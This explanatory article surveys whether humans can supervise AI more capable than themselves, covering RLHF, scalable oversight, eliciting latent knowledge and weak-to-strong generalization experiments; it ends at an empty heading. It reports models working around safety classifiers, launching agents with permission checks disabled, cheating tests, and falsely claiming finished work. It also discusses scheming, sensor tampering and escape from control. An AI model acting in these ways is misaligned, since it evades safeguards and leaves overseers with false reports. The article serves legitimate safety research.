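# Whether humans can monitor AI systems more capable than themselves, and whether training carries over to unfamiliar situations

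## What the claim says and how AI models are trained on human judgement

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude rely on people to judge whether the models behave well. People write sample answers for a model to learn from, pick the better of two answers, test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. These methods work only to the extent that those people can tell good work from bad. In December 2023, a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued that future models would produce work too complex for anyone to judge reliably, and that nobody yet knew how a model trained on human judgement would then behave. The argument concerns superhuman models, which outperform the best human experts either in one field (narrowly superhuman) or in nearly all fields (broadly superhuman).

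### From raw text to a trained assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust it to get better at guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody has to judge the guesses, because the text itself contains the right answer. The model learns a great deal this way, but continuing a web page is different from doing what a user asks. A model that has only been pretrained may well respond to a question with five more questions, since many web pages list questions one after another.

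*Fine-tuning* is further training on a much smaller set of examples or judgements, to shape the model's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained model, to make an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

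Writing answers is slow, so the contractors then moved on to ranking. For each of some 33,000 prompts the team collected answers from its models, showed a contractor between four and nine of them, and asked for an order from best to worst. (Nine ranked answers give 36 pairwise comparisons, which is why ranking is such an economical use of a person's time.) The comparisons went into training a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Training fits the numbers to this rule:

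$$P(\text{judge prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If A's score is one point higher, the judge picks A about 73 per cent of the time. The formula doesn't include whether A is actually the better answer, so a wrong answer gets the higher score if the judges prefer it.

In the last step, the assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and the team used reinforcement learning (adjustment by trial and error) to push the assistant towards answers that score well. They also penalized it for drifting too far from its earlier version, because a model trained hard enough against an imperfect scorer will produce answers that score well without being good. This step uses no human labels, so the reward model stands in for the contractors on answers that none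 of them has seen. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The training worked, in that judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. But that figure is itself a count of human preferences, mostly from the same contractors, so human judgement supplied both the training and the main test of it. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training data just under 70 per cent of the time. Most of the prompts asked for things like stories and lists of ideas, which any careful adult can assess, and much of the disagreement was presumably a matter of taste. But if all the judges made the same mistake, they would agree on it, and the reward model would learn it as a preference.

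Developers still follow this outline but have added steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company's safety report on a model it released in September, describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning towards a written statement of values. Paid crowd workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, and outside organisations test the model before release. AI now does some of the judging too. In one internal test, a model grades attempts to diagnose engineering faults by comparing them with causes that Anthropic's engineers had already found, so the grades still depend on human judgement.

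*Supervision* means judging a model's outputs in order to train it, while *monitoring* means judging them while the model is in use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored completions, but that figure includes only the cases the monitoring recognised. The card that reports these figures also lists Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at finishing covert side tasks undetected.

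### The claim, step by step

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, grant that RLHF is very effective when evaluators can tell whether a model's behaviour is good or bad. Their argument is about what happens when they can't:

1. Superhuman models will be capable of complex and creative behaviour that people cannot fully understand.
2. People will therefore be unable to judge some of that behaviour reliably, including on points that matter for safety.
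3. So if developers fine-tune a superhuman model on human judgements, it is unclear how the model will behave in the cases that people could not have judged.

One example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human supervisor would have to judge whether the code does what the user intended, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, and whether it is safe to run.

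These are hard in different ways. Running the code partly settles the question of intent, at least for the situations somebody thought to try. Safety is harder to check because the user wants the answer before running anything outside a sealed test environment. And a person who doesn't independently understand the code can't tell an honest answer about it from a dishonest one. Ouyang and colleagues had already met a version of this problem with much weaker models. They took honesty to mean that a model's output matches what it "believes". They had no way to check what it "believes", so they measured whether its statements were true, which requires someone who knows the truth.

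The conclusion in step 3 is weaker than people sometimes think, because "unclear" leaves open that a model fine-tuned on cases people can judge may behave as they would wish in all the others. Burns and colleagues hoped it would, and spent the rest of the paper testing the idea with a small model in place of the human. They object to relying on it without knowing whether it is true. Step 2 is also limited, since the claim is only that people will misjudge some behaviour. A user who cannot follow a million lines of code can still see that the program crashes.

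OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's short account of the research, describes humans as "weak supervisors", meaning they are less capable than the model they are training. Anthropic, a rival developer, shares the concern about supervising more capable models. Its *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company held back from general release, called it the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained but warned that the same methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems. Anthropic had reviewed an early version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had taken that precaution.

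### Bad judgements and missing ones

The claim involves two different problems that are often treated as one. The first is that people cannot judge the model's output. The second is that training on the outputs people did judge may not carry over to the model's behaviour in other cases.

Suppose a reviewer cannot follow a piece of code and approves it because the comments are tidy. If developers train on that approval, the model learns to write code with tidy comments. The fault is in the training data, so it can appear even in familiar situations. Burns and colleagues describe the obvious risk that a strong model may simply learn to imitate its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes.

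Now suppose that every judgement is correct, but all of them concern short programs. A model that does what users intend would pass every check, and so would a model that produces whatever a reviewer would approve, because the reviewer judges short programs correctly. The two models differ only on programs that the reviewer would misjudge, and the training data contain none. This is a question of *generalisation*, meaning how a trained model behaves on cases outside its training data, and it can arise without any superhuman ability. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a robot that learns to clean offices and then works on a factory floor, where the same habits might be dangerous. They called this problem distributional shift and listed it separately from the difficulty of supervising the robot.

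Training sometimes generalises well. InstructGPT's training data were more than 96 per cent English and contained very little about programming, yet the model could answer questions about code and would sometimes follow instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues found this out by reading its answers. When nobody can judge the work, reading it can't show whether training has generalised, and a failure could go unnoticed for a long time. The two problems therefore make each other worse, though their remedies differ. Better judging helps with the reviewer who falls for tidy comments, but the reviewer who has only seen short programs needs either a way to judge long ones or some reason to trust what the model does with them.

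### How the worry moved from cost to ability

Research on helping people judge such work is usually called *scalable oversight*. The term comes from the same 2016 paper, where it had a more modest meaning. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the owner of the office-cleaning robot really wants something like a high score from a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so developers rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on those. Amodei and colleagues proposed giving the robot the user's full verdict only occasionally and having it learn which quick checks predict that verdict. In this picture, a user who takes the time judges the result correctly, and the difficulty is how much time that takes.

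*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reduced the amount of human time needed to oversee training. People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and a learning system used their choices to estimate what they wanted. Feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions was enough, and a person could teach it a new and complex behaviour in about an hour. InstructGPT's training builds on this work. RLHF was therefore first developed to make oversight less time-consuming, and the 2023 claim is that it may not work when supervisors can't competently judge what the system does.

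The meaning shifted in between. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a practical guide from 2021, said that oversight would become a matter of safety rather than human effort once AI reached artificial general intelligence, because people would at some point be unable to tell whether a system was deceiving them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, kept both meanings, listing the expense of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all.

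The million lines of code show why the difference matters. A reviewer who got through 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. A company with a thousand reviewers could finish in an afternoon, provided the code splits into parts that make sense separately. But hiring more reviewers won't help if none of them can work out what the parts do together.

The older worry remains, though. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on how to extend human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated research produces. It also reports no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols, in the newer sense, in production.

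### Where models exceed experts in December 2026

AI models are now narrowly superhuman in a growing number of fields, but no released model is broadly superhuman. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, found that between 2023 and 2026 leading systems passed documented expert baselines on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks, including graduate-level science questions. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the company's newest model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Models still fall short in open-ended research. METR, an independent evaluator whose findings Anthropic printed in its September card, rated Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous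 measure of success and below expert level on the tests that required the most judgement. Anthropic's researchers found it stating guesses as facts and exaggerating how complete its work was, and did not think it was close to replacing senior staff. Those findings are from one model version ago, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of 20 November, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

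### Four views and four questions

Researchers who accept that models will become more capable than the people judging them still disagree about how serious a problem this is. Pessimists expect checking to fail and think nobody should trust training to carry over to cases that people can't check. Burns and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a strong model may already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so a weak supervisor only has to elicit it. In their experiments, large models outperformed the smaller ones that had supplied their labels. Advocates of scalable oversight would rather improve the judge, by having AI systems criticise each other's work or break it into pieces that a person can assess. Others think the problem is overstated, since people can often check a result without following how a model reached it, as with a computer-verified proof.

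Four questions divide them:

- How well do people catch errors in AI work, with and without help?
- Does training on easy cases improve behaviour on hard ones?
- Does trained behaviour hold up in situations unlike those in training?
- How much can experiments on existing models, which people can still mostly judge, reveal about models that people cannot?

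## The case that checking will fail and training cannot be trusted to carry over

The clearest account of why training might not carry over to cases that people can't check comes from researchers who were themselves fairly hopeful. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how developers could get a model to report what it has worked out when its users can't see it for themselves. (Paul Christiano had also led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, so he was worrying about a method he had helped to build.)

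### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI system guarding a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery. Developers therefore train a model, the *predictor*, to predict what the camera will show next, given some footage and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the system looks for actions whose footage they would rate highly.

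Some of those actions stop burglars, but others tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, and the footage looks just as good. A person who can't follow the actions can judge them only by the footage. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on them, since the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

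But the predictor must contain the missing information somewhere. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has hacked it and left, its calculations have to reflect the hack. The owner's question, whether the diamond is still in the room, is an ordinary one. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows", but they think cases like this are clear enough without one.

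The obvious thing to do is ask. Developers could add a second output to the predictor, a *reporter*, which answers questions by drawing on the predictor's own calculations. They would train it on simple scenes, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully about complicated ones. This seemed plausible to Christiano and colleagues at first sight. But training could produce either of two reporters:

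- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

In simple scenes people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give identical answers. After a theft that nobody could detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the system then uses the simulator's answers to choose its actions, it again has an incentive to tamper.

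### Two rules that fit the same labels

The same thing can happen in code review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers judge programs to be safe or unsafe, and that they are right about 99 per cent of short programs and 60 per cent of long ones. Developers train a model on 1,000 short programs, with the reviewers' verdicts as the labels. The model might learn to answer either of these questions:

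| What the model learns to answer | Labels it matches (1,000 short programs) | Correct answers (1,000 short programs) | Correct answers (1,000 long programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| What would a reviewer say? | 1,000 | 990 | 600 |

The worse rule fits the training data better because it reproduces the reviewers' ten mistakes. The two rules disagree on 400 of every 1,000 long programs. If the reviewers graded both models on those 1,000 programs, they would mark the truthful model wrong 400 times and the model that copies them right every time.

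How much ten labels matter depends on what sort of mistakes they are. If reviewers slip at random, no rule about reviewers predicts the slips, and a model could match those labels only by memorising them. The example assumes that the mistakes follow a pattern, such as approving unsafe code that has tidy comments. In that case one can put a rough size on the advantage of copying. To keep the rule "is it safe", a learner has to record which labels are exceptions, and for 1,000 labels with 1 per cent exceptions that takes about

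$$1000 \times \left[-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99\right] \approx 81 \text{ bits,}$$

or as much information as ten characters of text. Training doesn't literally count bits. But to the extent that it settles on compact explanations, it will settle on copying the reviewers if their habits take fewer than 81 extra bits to describe. With a million labels of the same quality the figure is about 81,000 bits, so collecting more of them only makes copying more likely.

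Christiano and colleagues set human mistakes aside, partly because they could think of several ways to get them close to zero. Correct the ten bad labels and copying loses its advantage, but the truthful rule doesn't gain one, since both now match all 1,000. (Burns and colleagues later measured how far real models copy their supervisors' errors.)

### Why the obvious repairs fall short

Better labels may not separate the two reporters either. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the footage. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. Training would penalize a reporter that imitates this observer, because it gets the answer wrong. But it would not penalize a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks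 all hundred, and that reporter would still miss any trick that no person would think of.

Another idea is to penalise complexity. A simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. With a small predictor, the dictionary may well be simpler. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor worked in terms of individual atoms, defining "a person in the room" might take more machinery than imitating a person does. Penalising slow answers has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues found it more promising because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

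The *ELK prize results*, from a contest for new proposals held by Christiano's Alignment Research Center, include a proposal that uses two situations with identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a simulator might earn the reward by letting its answers vary with some irrelevant hidden detail.

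None of this shows that dishonest reporting is likely. Christiano and colleagues rejected a training method if they could conceive of a single case in which it would fail, however improbable. Even by that standard, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists, and was no longer sure that the difficulty was fundamental. Real pessimism requires further argument about how much is at stake and how many attempts developers will have.

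### Work too powerful to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a long 2022 list of reasons for expecting disaster that people couldn't foresee the effects of an AI's plan for a "pivotal act" by reading it. He uses the term for a feat large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He thinks such a plan would exploit facts about the world that people don't know. He compares this to someone in the thirteenth century who could study the whole design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold. If people can trace all of a plan's effects in advance, he thinks the system that wrote it must be weaker than they are in that field, and so incapable of a pivotal act.

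This is too strong as a general principle, because checking can be much easier than finding. A mathematician who could never have discovered a proof can often confirm that it is right. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for plans that work through the physical world, because their effects depend on many things that nobody has written down and no proof checker covers.

He also thinks that the people doing the checking make errors regular enough for a model to learn, as the code review example assumed.

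Yudkowsky also argues that developers can't train a model on situations in which a mistake would kill everyone, so they must train it in safe ones and count on good behaviour carrying over. He expects ability to carry over much further than good behaviour. If a model has a false picture of the world, its predictions go wrong and training corrects it. But training doesn't correct a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every test and departs from them elsewhere. He gives the example of natural selection, which shaped people to leave descendants but didn't stop them from inventing contraception once they had enough technology.

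That is only one case, and developers can watch and correct a model in ways that natural selection could not. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 restatement of the argument, grants that machine learning is much less random than evolution. But it argues that both find the simplest solution that works and build on it, so a trained system ends up pursuing rough stand-ins for what its trainers wanted. Evolution similarly gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which was a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

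MIRI expects human feedback to break down "completely" once people aren't clever enough to understand a system's proposed solutions. It doesn't think testing will solve the problem either, because giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, won't tell you whether they would abuse real power. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively, and they want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

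Yudkowsky expects that researchers would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. Most of his pessimism comes from his belief that they will have to succeed on the first attempt that matters.

### One attempt

Commenters on *The Problem* argued about how much that belief proves. One compared a powerful AI to a dragon being raised in a city. Whether the harmless hatchling takes a day or a decade to grow, the owner's methods have to work the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. If two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one, developers might see early signs of twelve and anticipate another six, which leaves six they did not foresee.

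Another commenter replied that a difference between two situations doesn't make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone predicting failure has to say which differences matter and why. The commenter agreed that one difference is alarming, because an AI working against its developers might behave well until it could get away with behaving badly. The thread also quotes Christiano, who accepts that developers must get the first critical attempt right but thinks they can learn something from experiments beforehand. The need to succeed the first time is hard to dispute, so the real disagreement seems to be about how good the evidence from safe situations will be.

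The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He counts a situation as dangerous if it gives a model a real chance of escaping human control, and safe if it doesn't. Developers can train and test the model only in safe situations, and if it then does the wrong thing in a dangerous one, they may not get to try again.

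Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one, and engineers landed people on the moon without a full rehearsal. A model also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one.

He worries that five other things make the leap harder with advanced AI. People may not be able to tell good behaviour from bad, even in safe situations. They may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away, as developers have with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). Some situations can't be tested; for example, nobody can show a model a world in which someone has really cured cancer. The model may be trying to mislead its testers. And nobody can yet read a model's internal workings well enough to predict what it will do.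 Fewer tests are also safe as models improve, because a sufficiently persuasive system might be dangerous even to talk to.

He leaves more room for luck than MIRI does. Flawed training might produce a model that sometimes lies or cheats, but that model wouldn't necessarily try to seize control when it could. His later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar images, although they fail on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person. An AI with strange motives might be similarly reliable.

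### Failure without a hostile AI

Much of this supposes an AI that is working against the people who check it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, drop that assumption and still expect serious trouble. They wrote the paper at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. (One of them, Geoffrey Irving, debated Yudkowsky in August 2026 and is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence.)

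One popular plan for making advanced AI safe is to have AI agents do most of the research. Each generation of agents, together with human researchers, would estimate the chance that the next generation is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Developers would release the new agents if the estimate were low enough. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and ask whether people could rely on the estimate.

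Some of the work is easy to judge, such as whether a proof is correct or whether code for an experiment runs properly. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear test of success. People can still judge some of them well. For example, they can easily see that a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define what makes it so. The dangerous ones are *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement errs systematically. One example is deciding what an experiment implies about a model's behaviour after release. Researchers can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and see what happens, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results.

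Agents already oversell their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, and anyone who knows that a task is impossible can catch such a claim at once. Bowkis and colleagues are thinking of tasks on which reviewers have no such advantage, and they give five reasons why errors in AI research will be harder to spot than errors in human research:

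- Developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of. This weeds out the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so don't look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could tip off the model taking the test.
- Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) will tend to be wrong about the same things.
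- Agents can produce far more research than people can. Reviewers have less time for each piece, and the pieces can depend on one another in ways that nobody notices.
- Some arguments about superhuman systems may rely on ideas that people can't follow at all.

The point about approval is the strongest, because it assumes only ordinary training and reviewers with blind spots. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, but training directly adjusts a model in response to reviewers' verdicts. The point about arguments beyond human understanding is more of a guess.

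### Ten papers and one assumption

Reviewers can also go wrong even when every piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the successor looks very safe. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and an error in that theory would undermine them all.

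Some more invented numbers show how much this can matter. Start with even odds that the successor is scheming, and let each paper halve them. Ten independent papers bring the probability down to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that, after reading all ten, one should still give a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers show nothing and the odds return to even. The probability of scheming is then

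$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5 per cent, which is some fifty times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared theory, so an eleventh paper that relied on the same theory would hardly change the figure. A reviewer could check each paper's experiments and statistics perfectly and still approve a dangerous system.

In practice nobody would know the 10 per cent figure, or which assumptions the papers shared. People could ask an agent to select the few most important papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but they would then depend on the agent's judgement.

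Human science has the same weaknesses and makes progress anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave it up after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Being wrong about the aether for decades did little harm, but a developer who wrongly believes that a powerful model is safe may discover the mistake only by releasing it. This worry applies to failures that give no warning and can't be undone. If a model misbehaves in small ways first, developers can learn from them, and the argument is much weaker.

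If there is no warning, agents have to do these fuzzy tasks well the first time. Developers might train them on something easier and related, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope they become good at designing better ones. But such an agent learns only what the existing tests measure about honesty, and people who can't judge the new tests can't tell whether the skill has carried over. Bowkis and colleagues worry less than Yudkowsky does about the move from training to real use, because developers can keep training a model after release. Splitting a fuzzy task into easier parts may also help, but they expect some of the parts to need difficult judgement too, and they know of no existing method that properly recombines the answers when the evidence overlaps.

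### What the other views deny

Christiano and colleagues noticed in 2021 that people optimistic about AI safety tended to rely on one of two hopes. One was that training on questions people can answer would also produce honest answers to questions they can't. Burns and colleagues share this hope. They doubt that a strong model has to end up copying its reviewers, given what it may have learned in pretraining. If it doesn't, ten wrong labels in a thousand might do little harm.

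The other hope was that people could use scalable oversight to train somewhat weaker systems, which would then help with stronger ones. Advocates of this approach can accept that unaided reviewers judge only 60 per cent of long programs correctly, but they argue that reviewers can have help.

People who think the problem is overstated deny Yudkowsky's premise that work powerful enough to matter is beyond human checking.

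## The case that a weak supervisor can draw out what a strong model knows

Burns and colleagues hope that people can train a superhuman model well even if they can't judge all of its work, because the model may not need to learn the task from them. A model that can write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. People's labels then only have to show the model which question to answer, and it can answer from what it already knows. Burns and colleagues call this *eliciting* the model's knowledge.

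If this argument is right, a reviewer who grades a thousand programs for safety and gets a hundred wrong has still made it fairly clear that the task is to judge safety. But a model that simulates the reviewer would fit those grades too, and only experiments can show whether a real model learns to judge safety or to imitate the reviewer.

Burns and colleagues don't expect to control an arbitrarily powerful model this way. They share the plan of handing alignment research over to AI, so the method only needs to work on the first model that can do that research by itself. They suppose the gap between supervisor and model might then be no more than a 10,000-fold difference in computing power. They also assume that a pretrained model has no long-term goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive anyone, and that it already has a concept such as honesty, which extends to difficult cases the way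 people would want if they understood everything the model does. They say these assumptions may be false and need checking.

### Three training runs and a score

To test the idea, they put a small model in the place of the human supervisor and a large one in the place of the superhuman model. Each experiment takes three training runs:

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of a dataset, using the correct answers (the *ground truth*). This model is the *weak supervisor*. It then labels the other half, mistakes included.
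2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model, the *strong student*, on the supervisor's labels. Nothing tells the student which labels are wrong.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

All three models then answer new questions. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

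$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would also score 60 per cent, which is a PGR of 0. When a student beats its supervisor, researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalisation*. PGR doesn't measure how reliable the student is, though, and the student in this example still gets 30 per cent of the answers wrong.

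### What the students recovered

The 2023 experiments used pretrained models with the same general design and training text as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. There were three kinds of task:

- 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science, which the team turned into yes-or-no questions.
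- Chess puzzles, in which the model reads the moves so far and names the best next one.
- Reward modelling for ChatGPT, in which the model predicts which of two answers a person preferred.

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than 50 per cent. The share of the gap recovered also rose with student size, which is encouraging because future models will be further ahead of the people who train them.

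On chess it went the other way. A supervisor nearly as large as its student could get a PGR above 40 per cent, but with the smallest supervisors it was close to zero, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some large students even did worse after training on a much weaker model's moves than they had with no fine-tuning at all. (They had read many games between strong players in pretraining, so they were fairly good already.)

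Students did worst on reward modelling, where they usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Reward modelling is also the task most like what developers do with human judgements. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research, and they left open why reward modelling was so much harder than the language tasks.

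The large models' pretraining text probably included similar questions with human answers, which could explain the good results. So the team also tested image recognition, using a student that had learned only from unlabelled pictures. Its supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6 per cent of the time. The student reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9, a PGR of about 42 per cent. Elicitation can therefore work even when the student's pretraining data contains no examples of people doing the task.

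### Three ways to recover more

On the language tasks, the most successful remedy was to treat the student's own answers as a second set of labels. Burns and colleagues trained the student to make this quantity, the *confidence loss*, as small as possible:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the probability that the student gives to "yes" on question *x*, and *f<sub>w</sub>(x)* is the weak supervisor's probability. CE is the cross-entropy, which penalizes the student for differing from a target. The hatted term is the student's own answer rounded to yes (1) or no (0), and α is the weight given to that answer.

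The student's answer rounds to yes if the probability it gives to yes is above a threshold *t*, which the team reset for every batch of questions so that exactly half the answers were yes. They started α at 0, so the student at first learned only from its supervisor. Over the first fifth of training, they raised α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The formula amounts to training the student towards a blend of the two labels. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 and the student 0.8, which rounds to yes. With α at 0.75, the target is

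$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825,$$

so training makes the student slightly surer of its own answer. Without the extra term the target would be 0.3, and training would push the student towards "no".

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. But the calculation is the same when the student is wrong, so the method should help only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the models were close in size, which would make sense if the student can then answer few questions that its supervisor can't. The rounding step is also practical only for questions with a few possible answers, because it requires a rough estimate of how often each answer is correct.

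For chess, where wide gaps between supervisor and student had been the problem, the team tried *bootstrapping*. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, through two intermediate sizes to the final student. This improved PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling, which isn't surprising, since only in chess had narrow gaps given better results than wide ones.

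Extra training in predicting text helped with reward modelling. Before training on preferences, the student learned to predict the conversations and answers in the ChatGPT data, including the answers that people had ranked worst, without being told the rankings. This was meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model, much as a model trained on many online reviews forms a clear internal representation of whether a review is favourable. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned a little about good answers from the text itself.

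No remedy worked in every setting, and several failed. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60 per cent accurate, but not when they were 70 or 80 per cent accurate. Standard methods for stopping a model from fitting its training labels too closely made no significant difference.

### How much the students copied

The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. In the reward modelling experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved and then got worse within one pass through the data. They saw each example only once, so they were learning the kinds of mistake the supervisor made rather than memorising individual labels. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, this kind of training would end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

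On the language tasks, stopping training at the student's best point would have given a performance gap recovered (PGR) 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. But finding that point requires correct answers, which nobody will have for work that people can't judge. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out questions gave only about a third of that improvement.

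Yet to the team's surprise, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Large models seem to have trouble reproducing a small model's errors, at least from a limited number of examples.

That is encouraging only if human errors are similarly hard to reproduce. Burns and colleagues tested this by creating sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Students did far better than the labels they had learned from when the errors were random, but hardly improved on a supervisor they could imitate perfectly. This is the same distinction as in the code review example, between reviewers who make random mistakes and reviewers who are always misled by tidy comments.

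In the most extreme version, the team added the supervisor's opinion to the end of every question, so the student could copy it instead of predicting it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. A superhuman model that has read a lot of human writing might find human opinions almost as easy to predict, which is one reason to be careful about applying the better results to human supervisors.

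### Why a student can correct its supervisor

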